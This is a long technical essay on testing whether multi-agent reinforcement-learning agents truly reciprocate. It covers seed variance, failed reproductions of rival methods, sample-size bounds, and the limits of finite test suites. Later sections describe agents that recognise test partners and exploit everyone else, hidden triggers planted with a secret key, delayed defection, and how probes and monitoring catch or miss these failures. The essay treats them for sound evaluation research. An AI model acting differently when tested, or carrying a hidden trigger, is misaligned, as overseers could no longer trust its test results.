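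The researchers tried 128 combinations of settings with five seeds each. In one run, both agents clearly learned to cooperate, and they remained partly cooperative when a different training method took over. Four other runs with the same settings but different seeds failed. One ended with losses of 4.986 and 4.928, barely better than the 5 that mutual defection gives, and this small improvement disappeared as soon as the training method changed. In another, the agents partly cooperated for a while but stopped before the end.

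With six combinations, both players did better at the end of LOLA training than they would under mutual defection in at least three of five runs. The researchers ran each of these combinations another 20 times with new seeds. The lookahead in the table is the size of the partner's learning step that LOLA anticipates.

| Lookahead | Learning rate | Version of LOLA | Successes in 20 new runs | Successes that held for the last 5,000 steps |
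|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | Exact | 12 | 5 |
| 0.0003 | 0.003 | Approximate | 10 | 3 |
| 0.0003 | 0.003 | Exact | 7 | 4 |
| 0.003 | 0.0003 | Exact | 6 | 5 |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | Approximate | 5 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Exact | 1 | 1 |

All six had succeeded in at least 60 per cent of their first-round runs, but together they succeeded in only 34 per cent of the new runs. Some decline was likely, because choosing the best of many settings also selects for luck. A combination with a true success rate of 10 per cent has a 0.9 per cent chance of succeeding in three or more of five runs. Among 128 such combinations, about one would do so by luck, and the last row of the table may be an example.

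The results also depended on when training stopped. In 19 of the 41 successes, the agents beat mutual defection over the last 50 steps but not throughout the last 5,000.

The same paper has a far more reliable method, which first trains each agent to do well against copies of itself and against random policies. With this step, 26 of 28 seeds led to partial cooperation, compared with none of 26 without it. A difference that large is convincing even with fewer than 30 runs on each side.

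### Settings that decide which strategy appears

Simple learners train quickly enough for researchers to test the effect of the settings systematically. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) simulated pairs of Q-learning agents that remember only the previous round. The study covers 150,000 combinations of payoffs, weight on future rewards, learning rate and exploration rate, with 100 pairs for each.

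Schaefer counts a pair as cooperative if it can recover from mutual defection and neither player is exploited more than half the time. This definition excludes pairs of grim triggers and pairs of tit-for-tat players, so the share of cooperative pairs doesn't show where either strategy appears.

The boundary at which cooperative pairs began to appear depended on all four kinds of setting. When the incentive to cooperate was strong, the boundary was sharp, and a small change in the penalty for being exploited could shift the results from mostly uncooperative pairs to mostly cooperative ones. In the main simulations, agents initially valued every action as highly as permanent mutual cooperation. When they started with the value of mutual defection instead, fewer pairs learned to cooperate, but the boundary stayed in roughly the same place.

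The strategies also changed beyond the boundary. Win-stay lose-shift appeared first, but where the incentive to cooperate was strong, always-cooperate, which ignores what the partner does, tended to replace it as conditions became more favourable. A developer who adjusts settings to get the highest cooperation rate in self-play could therefore remove the reciprocity they wanted.

Differences between learners can matter as much as the settings they share. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, each of 2,500 agents repeatedly adjusted its chances of cooperating after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected, in the direction that most increased its own payoff. The population ended up always defecting when every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, but ended up playing a generous form of tit-for-tat when the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same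 average.

The explanation starts from when cooperation pays. If cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, an agent gains by cooperating more only if

partner's response (p − q) > c / b

In these simulations b was twice c, so the partner's response had to exceed 0.5. Early in training, all agents became less forgiving, and the fast learners also stopped rewarding cooperation. Some slow learners still rewarded cooperation when forgiveness was lowest, which made cooperating worthwhile for the others.

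Repeated simulations with 1,000 agents nearly always ended the same way when the settings were the same. With 10 agents, the outcomes were mixed because the few starting strategies differed more between simulations. Most reinforcement learning experiments on reciprocity train agents in pairs or small groups, so their results are likely to vary too.

### A benchmark ranking that changed

Large benchmarks take so much compute that they can rarely include many runs of each algorithm. For Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times in each game. An algorithm that fails in a third of its runs has about a 30 per cent chance of showing no failures in three runs.

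The first version of Melting Pot ranked the algorithms V-MPO, OPRE and ACB, from best to worst. In version 2.0, the order was ACB, V-MPO, OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues' main hypothesis is that ACB benefited from the addition of PopArt, a normalisation layer that V-MPO had used from the start. PopArt keeps learning stable when some games give much larger rewards than others.

PopArt probably isn't the whole explanation, because OPRE also gained it and fell to last place. The researchers had also added scenarios, changed their computing setup and readjusted the hyperparameters, but did not test these changes separately. They tuned the algorithms on a limited set of games without using the test scores, and warn that the results are not a definitive ranking. An algorithm's rank can therefore depend on a component unrelated to how it treats partners.

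### The DUOS tournament

In their November 2026 study, Lee and colleagues are unusually open about seeds, settings and failed reproductions. Their agent, DUOS, combines a small network that plays the game with a learned update rule that uses the record of each 20-round match to change the network before the next match. They trained the rule over many "lifetimes" of 100 matches, giving 40 per cent of the weight to copies of DUOS, 40 per cent to naive learners, 10 per cent to partners that almost always cooperate, and 10 per cent to partners that almost always defect.

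In the tournament, the rule was fixed, but the playing network started from a random policy and kept changing. Lee and colleagues also tried freezing the network, using the policy DUOS had reached after 50 matches unchanged from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds in the last match, compared with 92.9 per cent when DUOS kept adapting. A report on such an agent therefore has to say exactly what the tester froze.

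The tournament covered five games: the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt, Coins and matching pennies. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In every game except Coins, each pair of trained agents played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches. The researchers excluded pairings between agents of the same type and rescaled the scores in each game so that the worst entrant got 0 and the best got 1. DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma, second in matching pennies, third in Chicken and Coins, and fifth in Stag Hunt.

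DUOS had the highest overall average, 0.815, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.78 to 0.85. SHAPER came second with 0.713 and an interval from 0.64 to 0.78. Lee and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling training seeds rather than lifetimes, which is the right unit. But DUOS had only five seeds in most games and SHAPER three, and resampling can't produce a type of agent that none of those seeds produced. Patterson and colleagues show that intervals of this kind can be badly wrong when the number of runs is small.

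DUOS cooperated almost completely with copies of itself. This didn't depend on the agents having trained together, because agents from different seeds cooperated with each other in much the same way. DUOS also exploited naive learners in all five seeds, so behaviour that repeats across seeds isn't necessarily reciprocity.

### What the exploiter rounds added

Lee and colleagues also tried to make DUOS harder to exploit. In each of six rounds, they froze the update rule and trained a new exploiter against it. The exploiter could see DUOS's current policy before choosing its own. They then trained the rule for another 200 steps against a mixture of copies of itself, naive learners, every useful exploiter found so far, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift.

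To measure the effect, they trained one new exploiter against the rule from before the six rounds and another against the final rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitability is the exploiter's earnings against DUOS minus tit-for-tat's earnings against DUOS.

| Game | Before | After | Change, with 95% interval | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.232 (−0.292 to −0.171) | 10 of 10 |
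| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.029 (−0.114 to 0.057) | 3 of 5 |

The improvement in matching pennies is clear. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could easily be chance, and the tournament score rose only from 2.162 to 2.182 points a round. The final rule had also trained for 1,200 more steps than the earlier one and met more fixed strategies, so even in matching pennies we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the exploiters. A control with the same extra training but no exploiters would isolate their effect.

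The choice of training game had a larger effect. In Chicken, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Training the rule on Chicken instead raised DUOS's average score from 1.810 to 2.105 in a tournament without SHAPER, but it also raised exploitability from 0.020 to 0.885. With this training, DUOS learned to swerve when its opponent drove straight. All five seeds showed both changes. A tester who looked only at the average score would have preferred the much more exploitable rule.

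### Reproducing the rival methods

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked whether their copies of the rival methods reproduced the original results. With one exception, they wrote down each check and its pass mark before running it. The table gives the main checks for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocator rewards an agent according to how its actions affect its opponent's returns and how its opponent's actions affect its own.

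| Method | Requirement | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Return within 0.1 of the published one, and its opponent's within 0.2 | 2 of 2 seeds | Entered |
| SHAPER | At least 3.15 points a round | Average 2.97; 1 of 3 seeds | Entered with a warning |
| Reciprocator, published formula | Shapes its opponent in at least 5 of 8 seeds | 0 of 8 | Not used |
| Reciprocator, released code | The same | 8 of 8 | Entered |
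| LOQA, published settings | Published policy in at least 2 of 3 seeds | 1 of 3 | Excluded |
| LOQA, settings in released code | The same | 0 of 3 | Excluded |
| Advantage Alignment | Preset limits on the chance of cooperating after each outcome | 0 of 6 | Excluded |

Luck can't plausibly explain the Reciprocator result. If the paper's formula and the code worked equally well, and 8 of the 16 runs succeeded, the chance that all 8 would be runs of the code is 1 in 12,870. Someone who implemented the method from the paper alone would have wrongly concluded that it doesn't work.

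Other papers also listed hyperparameters that differed from those in their code. SHAPER's paper lists a learning rate of 0.01, but its configuration files use 0.1. For M-FOS in matching pennies, the published learning rate gave a return of 0.134 instead of the reported 0.20. A rate ten times higher, taken from one of the original scripts, gave 0.194.

A check also needs a control. In Coins, Reciprocator was supposed to make a naive learner choose coins of its own colour at least 52 per cent of the time, and it did in all four runs. But a naive learner also reached 53.1 per cent in one of two control runs without Reciprocator, so Lee and colleagues recorded the check as uninformative.

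### Why a failed reproduction may not refute a method

The failures of LOQA and Advantage Alignment are weaker evidence than they may appear in the table, partly because so few seeds were run. A method that works in 60 per cent of runs has a 35 per cent chance of failing LOQA's check by succeeding in at most one of three runs. Even a method that works in 80 per cent of runs would fail it 10 per cent of the time. No successes in three runs shows only that the true success rate is probably below 63 per cent.

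Missing information is a bigger problem for Advantage Alignment. Its developers released no code for the prisoner's dilemma experiment and did not print the payoffs. Lee and colleagues tried three seeds with the payoffs that LOLA, POLA and LOQA use, and three with 1.5 added to every payoff. Adding a constant leaves the gaps between payoffs, and therefore the incentives, unchanged. If the original payoffs had different gaps, neither version would have matched them. Schaefer's simulations show that the size of these gaps can determine whether agents learn to cooperate.

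The two failures may also share a cause. Lee and colleagues rebuilt Advantage Alignment on LOQA's code base after an adaptation of Advantage Alignment's released code failed. LOQA's published result did not reproduce with the LOQA code base, so a fault in that code could have affected both methods.

The checks covered only the policies learned in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so they don't contradict the two methods' results with unfamiliar partners in Coins. But they mean that the evidence for both methods still comes mainly from the developers' own runs, and that DUOS ranked first only among the methods Lee and colleagues could get to work.

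### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a method succeeds in every one of n runs, by a criterion fixed in advance. If its true success rate is s, the chance of this happening is sⁿ. The lowest rate that still gives at least a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record is

s = 0.05^(1/n)

If five out of five runs succeed, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is above 55 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, the developer needs 29 runs without a failure. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures is 5.2 per cent in 28 runs (0.9²⁸) and 4.7 per cent in 29 (0.9²⁹).

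| Runs, all successful | Success rate is at least | Chance of a perfect record if 10% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 55% | 59% |
| 8 | 69% | 43% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 29 | 90% | 4.7% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the developer fixed the hyperparameters beforehand and counted every run. If the developer restarted runs that looked unpromising, the bound does not apply to the method as published. It may apply to a method that includes the restarts, provided the rule for restarting is written down.

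Comparing two methods takes more runs than showing that one usually works. A tester needs about 80 runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80 and 60 per cent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends at least 10 seeds and describes 30 as comfortable. *Position* (2024) found that reliably identifying the best of several algorithms can take hundreds or thousands of seeds for each algorithm in each environment.

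Giving both methods the same seeds can make a comparison more precise, but only if seeds that suit one method tend to suit the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) examines this design in an economic simulation. Developers of large agents often can't afford even ten runs. They can still make well-supported claims about the agents they trained, as long as they don't present these claims as being about the method.

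### What developers should report

A reader can judge a claim about a training method if the developers publish:

- the result of every run, including failed and restarted ones, with the strategy each agent learned and its returns against each partner;
- the number of settings they tried, how they chose between them, and the results of the chosen settings on new seeds;
- the rule for stopping training and for choosing among saved versions of an agent;
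- the code, the exact payoffs and any differences between the code and the paper;
- the time and computing power they spent tuning their own method and each rival.

Developers have to make all these choices without using the partner suite, which is held out like the test families in a split of the Axelrod library. Choosing a seed by its test score breaks this rule even if the settings never change. If a method produces a reciprocator in only 20 per cent of runs, a developer who trains ten agents has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one. Releasing only that agent can be reasonable if the aim is to supply a good agent, but the developer needs to test it with new partners to confirm how well it reciprocates, and should also report the other nine runs.

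## What a finite set of partners can and cannot establish

An agent that plays tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and then always defects will pass every 100-round test of reciprocity. It makes the same moves as tit-for-tat during those rounds, whichever partner it meets, so using a better probe or a trained exploiter wouldn't reveal the difference. Games of 200 rounds would catch this agent, but not one that waits until round 201 to defect. To conclude anything beyond the games played, a tester has to assume something about the agent or its future partners.

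### How few histories a test visits

Before an agent makes its 20th move, its partner has made 19 moves, each C or D, so there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible histories of partner moves. A deterministic agent's own earlier moves follow from its partner's, so they add no further cases. Each match produces one of these histories. A tester who used all 240 strategies in the Axelrod library, and made them all deterministic, would therefore cover at most 240 histories, or less than 0.05 per cent. Before the 100th move, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ histories. If the agent chooses at random, its own moves vary too, and there are about 275 billion histories before the 20th move.

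Edward Moore proved a general version of this limit for finite-state machines in 1956. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that any finite set of observations fits the machine the observer has inferred, but also fits larger machines with extra states that the experiment never reached. Observations can therefore put a lower limit on the number of states but never an upper one. For example, tests can show that two-strikes grim trigger has at least three states, but no number of games can rule out a fourth.

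Extra states can be very hard to reach, even in a small machine. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe a strategy for the iterated prisoner's dilemma that defects until its partner plays a secret sequence of moves. With n states, the sequence can be n − 1 moves long, and any search method will miss at least one such sequence for the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, which is more than a million rounds for a machine with 21 states.

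The reverse case is more worrying for a test of reciprocity. An agent could play tit-for-tat until its partner happens to play a secret sequence of 20 moves, then defect forever. Such an agent also needs only 21 states if the sequence begins with a defection. Twenty states record how much of the sequence the partner has just played, and one is for defecting forever. A partner that chose its moves by coin toss would need at least a million rounds on average to trigger the permanent defection.

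Ordinary training gives an agent no reason to learn a secret sequence, so agents like this are unlikely to arise unless somebody designs them. But training can leave faults in situations that rarely come up. For example, KataGo failed to notice that a ring of stones was threatened.

### What a limit on the number of states makes possible

A tester can determine everything a deterministic agent will do if they know the maximum number of states it has and can reset it reliably. This follows from a result in Lee and Yannakakis's *Conformance Testing* that n − 1 moves are enough to distinguish any two states that behave differently in a machine with n states. Two ten-state machines can be treated as one machine with 20 states, so if they behave differently, some sequence of 19 or fewer partner moves will reveal it. The 524,288 games that cover every history of 19 partner moves therefore determine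 how a ten-state agent plays in a game of any length. For an agent of unknown size, the same games show only its first 20 moves.

Checking whether an agent follows one particular rule takes fewer games. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) describes a software-testing method that works equally well here. The tester estimates the maximum number of states the agent could have, then chooses short sequences of partner moves that together use every transition in the expected machine. For tit-for-tat, the sequences C, DC and DD do this. The tester extends each sequence with every possible continuation, up to a length that depends on how many extra states the agent might have, and compares the agent's moves with the expected ones. For tit-for-tat, the method requires the following numbers of games.

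| Maximum number of states | Games needed | Partner moves in the longest game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 768 | 10 |
| 20 | 786,432 | 20 |
| 30 | 805,306,368 | 30 |

Each additional state that the agent might have doubles the number of games needed to test it. An agent that plays tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and then defects has 199 states, because for most of the game it must track both the round number and its partner's last move. Ruling out every faulty machine of that size would take a 60-digit number of games. But a tester who suspected this rule could catch it in one 101-round game with a cooperating partner. Good guesses about how an agent might fail therefore help far more than extra games chosen without them.

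It is hard to find a limit on the agent's number of states that is both small and true. Chow leaves the limit to human judgement, usually based on the design in hand. Every computer program has a finite number of states, as Peleska (2008) notes, but the limit set by the hardware is far too large to be useful. A recurrent network that carries 100 numbers of 32 bits each from round to round could have up to 2³²⁰⁰ states. A small state machine extracted from the network doesn't give a limit either, because its size only shows how many states the tester has found so far.

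Angluin's learning algorithm, L\*, has the same difficulty. It builds a machine without needing an expected rule, using two kinds of query described in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. A membership query here is a request for what the agent does after a given sequence of partner moves, which the tester can answer by resetting the agent and playing the sequence. An equivalence query is a request to confirm that the machine built so far is correct or, if it isn't, to supply a sequence on which it differs from the agent. Nobody can answer that for an agent they know only from its moves, so the tester has to substitute Chow's method, which needs a limit on the number of states, or random games, which may miss rare differences. L\* quickly produces a good hypothesis about a small machine, but confirming it still takes many tests.

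Without a limit on states, it can be impossible to find a program that fully exploits an agent. Fortnow and Whang prove that there is an agent that an efficient program can run, but whose best reply no computer program can play or come close to. Testing that agent against any programmed exploiter would therefore underestimate how exploitable it is.

### When the agent cannot be reset

Suppose the tester has only one continuous game with the agent and defects in round 5. If the agent plays grim trigger, it will defect from round 6 onwards whatever its partner does. The tester has learned how the agent responds to a first defection in round 5, but can no longer find out how it would have responded to a first defection in round 50. An agent that punishes an early first defection forever but forgives a later one would produce the same record.

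Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, describe the corresponding problem for a learning agent. Their algorithm explores by assuming that its opponent will respond as favourably as possible to any history it hasn't yet seen. It eventually finds the best reply if every history remains reachable. Against grim trigger, the first defection can make other histories unreachable, and the algorithm then finds only the best reply to the part of the opponent's strategy it has seen. This problem disappears if the game can be restarted.

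Some methods do not need a reset. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, use sequences of moves that reveal which state a machine has ended up in. One move is enough for tit-for-tat, because it always cooperates next after its partner cooperates. Their method still needs someone to supply counterexamples to wrong guesses. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* presents a method that does not need counterexamples for machines in which random moves soon visit every state. Neither method can reconstruct the early behaviour of a grim agent that is already punishing, because no sequence of moves leads back to it. The second method also does not cover the agent with the secret sequence, because random moves take too long to reach its last state.

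Resetting a frozen network is usually easy because the tester can reload its starting state before each game. Resetting is harder if somebody else owns the agent and it may keep records of past partners. An agent like DUOS, which keeps adjusting its policy between matches, also violates the assumption that the machine doesn't change during the experiment. The tester can save a complete copy, including the part that learns, and start each test from it, but the results then apply only to the agent starting from that point in its history.

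### Partners drawn from a declared distribution

A tester can instead estimate how often the agent reciprocates without trying to identify its rule. This requires a declared distribution, such as a program that generates partners at random. The tester freezes the agent, draws new partners independently, and decides for each one whether the agent reciprocated, using a criterion fixed in advance. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, confirms that estimates from fresh random samples are mathematically sound. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the share observed with n partners will, with at least 95 per cent probability, be within this margin of the true share:

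Margin = √(ln 40 / 2n)

The margin is about 14 percentage points with 100 partners and 4 with 1,000. If an agent reciprocates with 940 of 1,000 partners, the tester can be confident that it would reciprocate with roughly 90 per cent or more of the partners the program generates. This holds for any agent, including one with a secret sequence and any number of states, because the randomness comes from the choice of partners.

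The guarantee covers only partners generated by that program, in games with the same payoffs and the same distribution of lengths. It can extend a little further if the tester knows how much the mix of partners will change. Suppose the agent fails with 2 per cent of test partners, and no type of partner is more than five times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use can then be at most 10 per cent. The test sets no limit on the failure rate with types of partner that the program never generates.

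Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how misleading a test can be when a failure depends on something rare in testing and common in use. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car that hardly ever met snow in its tests and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. In a test of reciprocity, the rare condition might be a partner who defects for the first time after a long period of cooperation. If such partners make up a fraction ε of the test distribution, the number of partners a tester needs for a probability 1 − η of meeting at least one is

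m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

If one in 1,000 of the partners available for testing is of a given type, a tester who draws partners at random needs about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of that type. Suppose the tester uses only 100, that 30 per cent of partners in actual use are of this type, and that the agent might fail with all of them. Then, for any method of estimating the failure rate in use, there is a case in which the expected error is at least 6.8 percentage points.

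Choosing each new partner based on earlier results doesn't necessarily help. If the histories that trigger the failure are scattered at random, the chance of finding one in m attempts is at most mε, whatever search method the tester uses. Exploiter training does much better than this only when partial progress gives some sign that the search is on track. For example, an exploiter that gains a little from one unpunished defection can learn to try two. In Fortnow and Whang's example, the partner gets no such sign, because it sees only defections until it has completed the whole sequence.

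Testing an agent with unfamiliar partners matters less when its future partners are few and well known. Talwar concludes that a model's outputs on test cases that may have been in its training data allow accurate evaluation only if a small number of cases account for nearly all of the distribution. For example, if 95 per cent of an agent's future partners will play one of five known strategies, testing it with those five shows how it will behave with that 95 per cent, even if it trained with all five. This test would not show how it will behave with unfamiliar partners.

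### Four claims and the evidence for them

A report that an agent "learned to reciprocate" can mean any of the four claims in the table. The last column gives an agent for which the claim in that row is true but the claim in the next row is false.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Agent that falls short of the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent scores well on this suite | Enough games to measure both players' returns with each partner | Always-defect, if the suite has many unconditional cooperators |
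| It behaves reciprocally on this suite | Its responses to cooperation and defection after the same history, with each partner | An agent that copies its partner's first move for the whole game, if no partner in the suite ever changes its move |
| It reciprocates across a distribution of partners | Fresh random draws from the distribution, a frozen agent and a criterion fixed in advance | Tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and then defection, if the games are shorter |
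| It has a stable cooperative disposition | Evidence that it keeps reciprocating when partners, payoffs, game lengths and oversight change, and an explanation of what produces this behaviour | – |

The tester can strengthen the second claim by adding games in which a partner departs from its script. If the agent passes those too, the claim covers the departures the tester tried.

Testing more partners is not enough to get from the third claim to the fourth. A disposition is a tendency that lasts when circumstances change, and nobody can write a program that generates every circumstance an agent might meet. Researchers therefore have no distribution to sample from and cannot calculate a margin of error. To get evidence of a disposition, they have to deliberately change conditions in ways that would make a less stable agent stop reciprocating.

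### Agents that recognise test partners

An agent that recognises its test partners could reciprocate with them and exploit everybody else. Eight well-chosen rounds could in principle be enough to identify any one of 240 known deterministic strategies, because eight C-or-D moves can form 256 patterns. Several teams in the Melting Pot contest tried to make their agents distinguish teammates from bots, although for a different purpose.

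Keeping the partners secret until the agent is frozen prevents it from memorising them, but they may not stay secret. Talwar points out that hidden test sets may leak through intrusions or through repeated use, since people can learn something about them from every published score.

New partners can also share a recognisable style with old ones. In Coins, scripted bots might all take the shortest route to a coin and never hesitate, and an agent could respond to that style even in a bot it has never met. A tester can check for this with two partners that steal the same coins at the same steps but move differently in between. If the agent retaliates against only one of them, it is responding to how the partner moves as well as to the thefts.

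Keeping the test partners secret offers no protection if somebody has planted a hidden trigger in the agent. Srivastava uses functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Under standard assumptions about such functions, a partner with the key can trigger behaviour that no tester without it could find in any practical amount of time. This result concerns deliberate sabotage and gives no reason to think that training produces such triggers by itself.

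### Defection near a known end

An agent that knows when a game will end may stop cooperating as the end approaches, and a test that stops earlier would miss the change.

Random endings remove the known last round, but they also make long games rare. With a 5 per cent chance of stopping after each round, only about 0.6 per cent of games reach round 101. A tester would need about 500 games for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one that long, so the agent that starts defecting after 100 rounds would probably pass a smaller test. Adding some very long games solves this for any length the tester can run.

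Games with random endings also don't show how the agent behaves when it knows when the game will end, which may matter when the agent is deployed. The tester can run two sets of games of the same length with the same partners, tell the agent the length in only one set, and compare its cooperation in the last ten rounds between the two sets. This works only for agents that can receive the length as an input.

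### Cooperation that lasts only while it pays

Most tests of reciprocity use games in which an agent gains by cooperating with a reciprocator. We would expect a purely selfish agent that had worked out its best reply to cooperate in these games too. To distinguish reciprocity from self-interest, the tester has to change the game so that the agent no longer gains by cooperating.

With the usual payoffs, one way is to lower the chance that the game continues after each round. The table shows what an agent can expect to earn from tit-for-tat.

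| Chance of another round | Always cooperating | Alternating, starting with defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 26.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.7 |

A selfish agent that understands the game should cooperate with tit-for-tat when the chance of another round is 0.9 and exploit it when the chance is 0.5. If the agent continues to cooperate at 0.5, it may have a more general habit of reciprocating, or it may not have worked out that alternating between defection and cooperation would score higher. Many frozen agents can't observe the payoffs or the chance of another round, so they will play the same way in both games regardless of how they would respond to the incentive. The comparison is informative only for agents that receive the rules or rewards as an input, such as language models.

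Retraining the agent with new payoffs is a different experiment, because it tests the learning method. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), memory-one learners play a repeated game in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to give its partner a larger benefit. When the benefit was twice the amount given up, grim trigger could be stable but win-stay lose-shift could not. When it was four times that amount, and the agents explored little and gave great weight to the future, win-stay lose-shift was stable and grim trigger was not. An agent that keeps learning after the test could therefore switch from one form of reciprocity to another if the payoffs change, which would also change how it responds to a partner who returns to cooperation.

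If an agent stops cooperating when cooperation no longer benefits it, the third claim can still be true for games in which cooperation does benefit it. The fourth claim would be false, unless it covered only such games from the start.

### Inspection and monitoring

Inspecting the policy can reveal responses that no test game has triggered. If the agent uses a small table of values, as in Kasberger and colleagues' experiments, the tester can read every rule. Software testers have a similar advantage when they can read a machine's current state. Lee and Yannakakis show that if these readings are reliable, testers need only go through every transition in the expected machine once and check the state after each. A recurrent network's hidden state also contains everything the network carries forward, but nobody has a list of what each combination of numbers means.

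A tester may still be able to train a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal numbers and estimates whether it is in a particular condition, such as "about to stop reciprocating". Srivastava calculates that if the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the condition is present and when it is absent, about 62,000 cases are enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If the failures were directly visible, by Hoeffding's inequality about 740 cases would be enough. Probes are therefore most useful when a failure can't be seen from the outside. The tester also needs examples of the failure to check the probe against, and may not have any if the failure has never occurred.

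Monitoring an agent in use covers some of what tests miss, because it samples the partners that the agent meets in use. In the earlier example, the dangerous type of partner made up one in 1,000 test partners and 30 per cent of partners in use. On average, the agent would first meet one after 1,000 games in testing, but after three or four in use. By then the agent has failed with a real partner, so monitoring suits cases where a single failure does little harm and somebody can quickly withdraw the agent.

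A monitor also has to recognise a failure. An agent that defects in round 60 may be retaliating for something its partner did in round 59, or it may have stopped reciprocating. To find out which, the developer has to rerun a copy of the agent saved just before the partner's move, this time with a partner that cooperates.
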